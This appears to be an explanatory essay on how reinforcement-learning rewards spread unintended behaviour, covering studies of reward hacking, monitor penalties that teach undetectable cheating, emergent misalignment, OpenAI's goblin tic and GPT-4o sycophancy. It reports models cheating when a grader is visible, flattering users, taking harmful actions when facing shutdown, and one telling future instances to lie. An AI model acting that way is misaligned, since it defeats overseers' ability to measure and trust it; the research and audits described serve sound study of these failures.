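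*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training tasks also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A plausible reason is that a specific habit pays off only in the tasks it suits, while thinking about the reward can help in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. When starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is nearly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. This would be a problem for developers, who also want varied tasks because they help a model learn general skills. However, real networks may not behave like the toy model.

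Real models show signs of reward-seeking. Bronson Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, writes that models in coding environments reason about a literal "grader" and search for one.

### A model trained on flawed tasks

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how training on flawed tasks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many badly designed or impossible to complete. The model came to cheat habitually on graded tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training.

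However, it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with violent plans or to escape its developers' control. But when the researchers told the model that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

The bad behaviour therefore spread widely among graded tasks but hardly at all beyond them. Astral Codex Ten says this could be very good news, because it would mean that the harm from automatically graded training stays within situations that resemble it, even though the skills learned there carry over to ordinary use.

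A model that behaves badly only when it detects a grader could still do so in ordinary work, which can resemble a graded task. Software projects contain automated tests, and users often say that they will check or score a result. Schoen thinks that models reason about which graders are likely in a given situation, rather than drawing a strict line between graded and ungraded environments. If so, a model could behave somewhat worse whenever grading seems somewhat likely.

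*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that reward hacking can generalise to deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research. Anthropic's result shows that such generalisation is not inevitable, but it concerns one model and one collection of environments.

### Side effects of a penalty

To discourage cheating, a monitor can read each attempt and subtract reward when it detects any. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

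The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 89% of the time, cheats detectably 10% of the time and cheats undetectably 1% of the time. Honest attempts earn a reward of 0.5 on average, because some fail, and cheating earns 1. After training with β = 0.1, the model cheats detectably 86% of the time and undetectably 9% of the time. If the monitor cuts the reward for detected cheating to 0, detectable cheating almost disappears and honest attempts rise from 5% to 37%, but undetectable cheating rises from 9% to 62%. A designer who measured cheating with the same monitor would miss this remaining cheating and conclude that the problem was solved.

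Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method in which the model still learns from attempts that the monitor flags as cheating, but only in a designated set of extra parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. Perhaps detected and undetected cheating rely on the same skills, so the extra parameters come to hold both. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear whether the separation would work in a large model that cheats in many ways.

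### Why spill-over can be good or bad

In both the OpenAI and the Anthropic results, behaviour spread beyond the training tasks, but to different extents. Trait training on health conversations affected many kinds of evaluations, while training on flawed tasks affected other graded tasks but had little effect on ordinary conversations.

A cue could explain this. If every task that rewards cheating has a recognisable grader, a model can learn to cheat only when it recognises one. This training doesn't push it to cheat elsewhere, and its earlier training discourages cheating. OpenAI's conversations were realistic, so they probably contained less to distinguish them from everyday use. If this explanation is right, a reward's side effects extend to any situation the model can't distinguish from those in which it earned the reward.

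In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues described emergent misalignment. They trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice and express admiration for Hitler in conversations unrelated to code. But if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model could write it without becoming malicious in general. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Anthropic's model may similarly have treated cheating as an accepted part of passing its training rather than as evidence of bad character. Evans's models learned from examples instead of a reward, so the comparison is indirect.

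A more controlled experiment also suggests that the meaning a model attaches to a behaviour affects how the behaviour spreads. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* describes work by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They trained two identical models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. They then trained both models on the same examples of these preferences. The first model moved toward pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in other areas, such as art and fashion.

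The team found that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the values. Including both in the same data was not enough, which suggests that the documents' discussion of values did not change the models' views by itself. The same approach reduced the rate of harmful actions by an agent that learned it was about to be shut down, from 54% to 7% for one model and from 68% to 5% for another. The researchers have not tested whether these effects survive reinforcement learning. If they do, two policies trained on an identical reward could ask clarifying questions at the same rate but differ in their other behaviour, depending on what each had learned beforehand about why an assistant should ask.

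The kind of behaviour may matter as well. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait style of writing, requires no planning and appears everywhere once training has reinforced it. Breaking into a system to pass a test requires a plan that makes sense only where there is a test. John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 study of overoptimisation, seems to distinguish cases by the type of grader instead. A model can hack an automatic test but can only flatter or mislead a grader that applies a rubric. If it treats people as rubric graders, its misbehaviour toward them will be subtler. Both ideas imply that rewarding clarifying questions would spread mannerisms more readily than schemes, though neither writer offers an experiment to support this.

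The studies also differ in the amount of data. OpenAI mixed a small share of trait conversations into regular training, while Anthropic deliberately concentrated on bad environments. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same flawed tasks, with the grader visible in all, half or none of the tasks, and then test each copy in ordinary conversations.

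### What a narrow measure misses

An outer loop that tunes a reward on the rate of clarifying questions does not measure any of these effects. If two rewards both bring the rate to 80%, but one also makes the assistant more honest and the other makes it flatter people, the designer's choice between them will depend only on measurement noise.

A designer can predict some side effects with little work before training, by sampling replies from the current policy, labelling them for a list of traits and checking which traits occur more often with the target behaviour. With 1,000 replies to ambiguous requests, 100 of them questions, the designer in the earlier example would find that praise is about 40 percentage points more common in questions than in other replies, with a standard error of about 5 points. If training then raises the rate of asking from 10% to 80%, praise should rise by about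 28 points, give or take 4. This prediction assumes that training favours all questions equally, and it covers only the traits on the list and the requests in the sample.

Detecting effects on other requests requires evaluations after training, and OpenAI's results show why these should include fields that the reward never covered. Anthropic's model shows that the result can also depend on the setting of the test. For example, if a model misbehaves on half of the requests that mention a grader and on no others, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 1% on a test set where 2% of the requests mention a grader, and zero on a test set where none do. Running the same requests with and without a visible grader, and reporting the two rates separately, would reveal the difference.

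## Reports from deployed systems

Two accounts from OpenAI describe how new rewards changed ChatGPT in ways the company had not intended. They cover reward tuning in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but neither has a gold model or a true score. The evidence is limited to what staff and users noticed and what OpenAI then measured and published.

### A reward that favoured goblins

ChatGPT's users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". The Nerdy system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. OpenAI also trained the model with a reward for this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

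OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

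These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A rise of 175% could be from 4 replies in a million to 11, or from 4% of replies to 11%. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) argues that frequency alone does not establish a tic, and compares how common a word is with how common it is in comparable text. If more people had started using ChatGPT for fantasy games, for example, "goblin" would have become more common without any change in the model.

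Better evidence came a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the average Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. The system prompt explains part of this, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy. Neither explains why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in training.

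### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions had risen from 5% to 20% of replies with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1% to 0.4% of replies without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to replies without the prompt.

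This is a problem for the idea, discussed in the previous section, that a recognisable cue confines a rewarded behaviour to contexts where the cue appears. Every rewarded example contained the Nerdy prompt, and the model clearly responded to it, yet the habit also became more common without the prompt. The case fits Nostalgebraist's distinction better, since using a favourite metaphor is a reflex that needs no planning.

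Training on a model's outputs can carry a habit into later models. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful replies, some of those replies contain creature words, and the words become more common in the outputs the model produces during training. Some of these outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given replies, and the resulting model uses the words more readily.

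The formula for the best policy shows why such a loop matters. Suppose a reward favours a word by an amount equal to β, which multiplies the word's odds by 2.7. If 1% of replies contain the word before training, about 2.7% do afterwards. If the next model learns from those replies and then trains on the same reward, the rate reaches about 7%. Removing the reward at that point would not bring the rate back to 1%, because the reference model now uses the word more often.

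Something like this probably happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when it wasn't using that personality. OpenAI does not say whether it also trained GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy reward, so the fine-tuning data may not be the whole explanation.

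As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex, its coding agent, never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes the instruction.

Outsiders who saw this instruction struggled to work out where the habit came from. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which had seen creature words increase in its own traffic without any such instruction. The post's author also asked five GPT models for, among other things, a creature beginning with G, and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. The author took such results as evidence against a training artefact and leaned slightly toward a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But asking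 for a creature's name does not test whether a model uses creatures in metaphors, and ten replies are too few to detect a rare habit.

### Comparing outputs with and without a feature

OpenAI found the responsible reward with an audit that other developers could repeat. It has three steps:

1. Choose a feature that a program can detect, such as the word "goblin" or "gremlin".
2. Collect the outputs that the model produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, and subtract the average reward of those without the feature from the average reward of those with it.
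3. Repeat this for each reward signal and each dataset, and look for a signal that consistently favours the feature.

Codex made these comparisons for OpenAI. The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task matters because differences between tasks can look like an effect of the wording. Suppose a reward averages 0.8 on fantasy stories and 0.4 on an equal number of mathematics answers, and that half of the stories and 1% of the answers mention goblins. If the two tasks were pooled, outputs that mention goblins would score about 0.26 higher on average than those that don't, even if mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward.

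The 76.2% is suggestive but not overwhelming. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the differences. The percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour. If a reward were indifferent and each of 21 datasets were a fair coin flip, it would do at least this well about 1.3% of the time. A search through ten such rewards would turn up at least one result this strong about 12% of the time. With hundreds of datasets, chance could be ruled out. Separate data showing a concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses also point to the same reward.

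Outputs for the same task also differ in many ways, which is a harder problem for the audit. The Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playful writing, and playful writing probably mentions goblins more often. If playful outputs score 0.2 higher, and 90% of the outputs that mention goblins are playful compared with 40% of the rest, the audit will show that outputs mentioning goblins score 0.1 higher on average, even if the word itself has no effect on the score.

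Whether the reward favours the word "goblin" itself or playfulness in general hardly matters for predicting what training will do, because the word would spread along with playfulness, as praise did with clarifying questions in the previous section's example. The distinction matters a great deal for repairing the reward. If the reward favours playfulness, penalising the word would do little, because the policy could turn to some other playful phrase. OpenAI removed the whole reward signal, which works in either case.

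*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate a feature of a reply from other features that accompany it. A language model rewrites each reply to add or remove the feature and leave everything else unchanged. Because the model also makes unrequested changes, it rewrites the result a second time to reverse the first change, and the method compares the two rewrites.

One test measured the effect of a film review beginning with a vowel, which should not change its score. The researchers had added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, and a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, so the vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points. But the rewriter had also corrected the errors. When it rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the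 vowel had no effect.

The correction is exact on average if the unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's. When Reber and colleagues applied it to real reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison showed, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models, so the question remains open. For the Nerdy reward, a developer could replace each goblin with a plain image, put the goblin back, and compare the scores of the two versions.

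### Features that nobody has named

All of these comparisons test for a feature that someone had already named. OpenAI could test for mentions of goblins because a researcher had noticed some and asked about them. An audit of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" would not have revealed a preference for pigeons, or for a sentence rhythm that no one had described.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the features. It reads two replies that a reward model has scored and describes behaviours that might explain the difference in score. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. After the explainers were trained on the results of such tests, 38% to 48% of their proposals passed, depending on the reward model and the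 explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. The proposals that passed relied on single rewrites, which can introduce other changes.

A developer can also begin with users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one failure, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed rows without asking which the user meant, and the user lost all of their data.

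No one had to name these failures beforehand, but the method is less likely to catch failures that users enjoy. Users can find a single goblin charming, for example. Flattery is a more serious case because it may well improve the user's mood.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

About a year before the goblin report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a rollout that began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

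The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

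OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are flattering before reinforcement learning, the primary reward scores those replies 0.3 lower than others, and β is 0.1. Training on the primary reward alone reduces flattery to about 1%. Suppose instead that a second signal gets half of the weight and the primary reward stays just as accurate. If the second signal scores flattering replies the same as others, the penalty shrinks to 0.15 and the rate ends at about 5%. If it scores them 0.4 higher, their combined score is 0.05 higher than that of other replies, and the rate rises to 29%.

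Testing changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. If three changes each double the odds of flattery, any one alone would raise a 5% rate to about 10%, which a tester could easily overlook. All three together would raise it to about 30%.

### The tests that passed

Before the launch, OpenAI's usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good, including the ones that tested behaviour. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Because sycophancy was already a known risk, a paired audit of the thumbs-up reward could have looked for it.

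The company also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. They seemed to like the new one. But such tests rely on side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the ratings were also part of the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, their ratings reinforce it during training and then improve the update's test results before launch.

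Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said it "felt" slightly off. Testers had not been asked to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did not mention the testers. In it, the company attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticised that post as "relatively thin" and compared the fuller account to a good report on a service outage.

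In the second account, OpenAI committed to treating problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the problems are hard to quantify and the A/B results are good. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. The first post had promised users a choice of default personalities, the kind of feature that the Nerdy reward later supported.

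### Missing reruns and unpublished failures

Both accounts describe consequences that no laboratory experiment could match. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and some of them relied on it for deeply personal advice. But the causes are less certain. Returning to the earlier version of GPT-4o shows that the update as a whole was responsible, but not which part of it. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice from the same starting point, with and without that reward, and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such comparison for either the thumbs-up reward or the Nerdy reward.

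Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Because this removed a system prompt from a model that had already finished training, the drop shows how much the prompt contributed but not what the reward had done. Fein and colleagues provide some independent support, having found that good reward models still have problems with sycophancy and favour the styles of particular models, though they did not study the rewards that OpenAI used.

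Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's reward weights, training data or audit results, and they usually see only the failures that the company noticed and chose to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a failure that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September 2026, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites.

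OpenAI has since adopted a framework for publishing reports of misbehaviour sooner, whether or not it has explained or fixed the problem. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports, including one in which a model told future instances of itself to lie. Faster publication should make the record less selective, though these reports may explain less than the one on goblins did. The record will still omit failures that nobody has noticed. The reports also leave out the rewards that OpenAI added without trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how often a new reward goes wrong.
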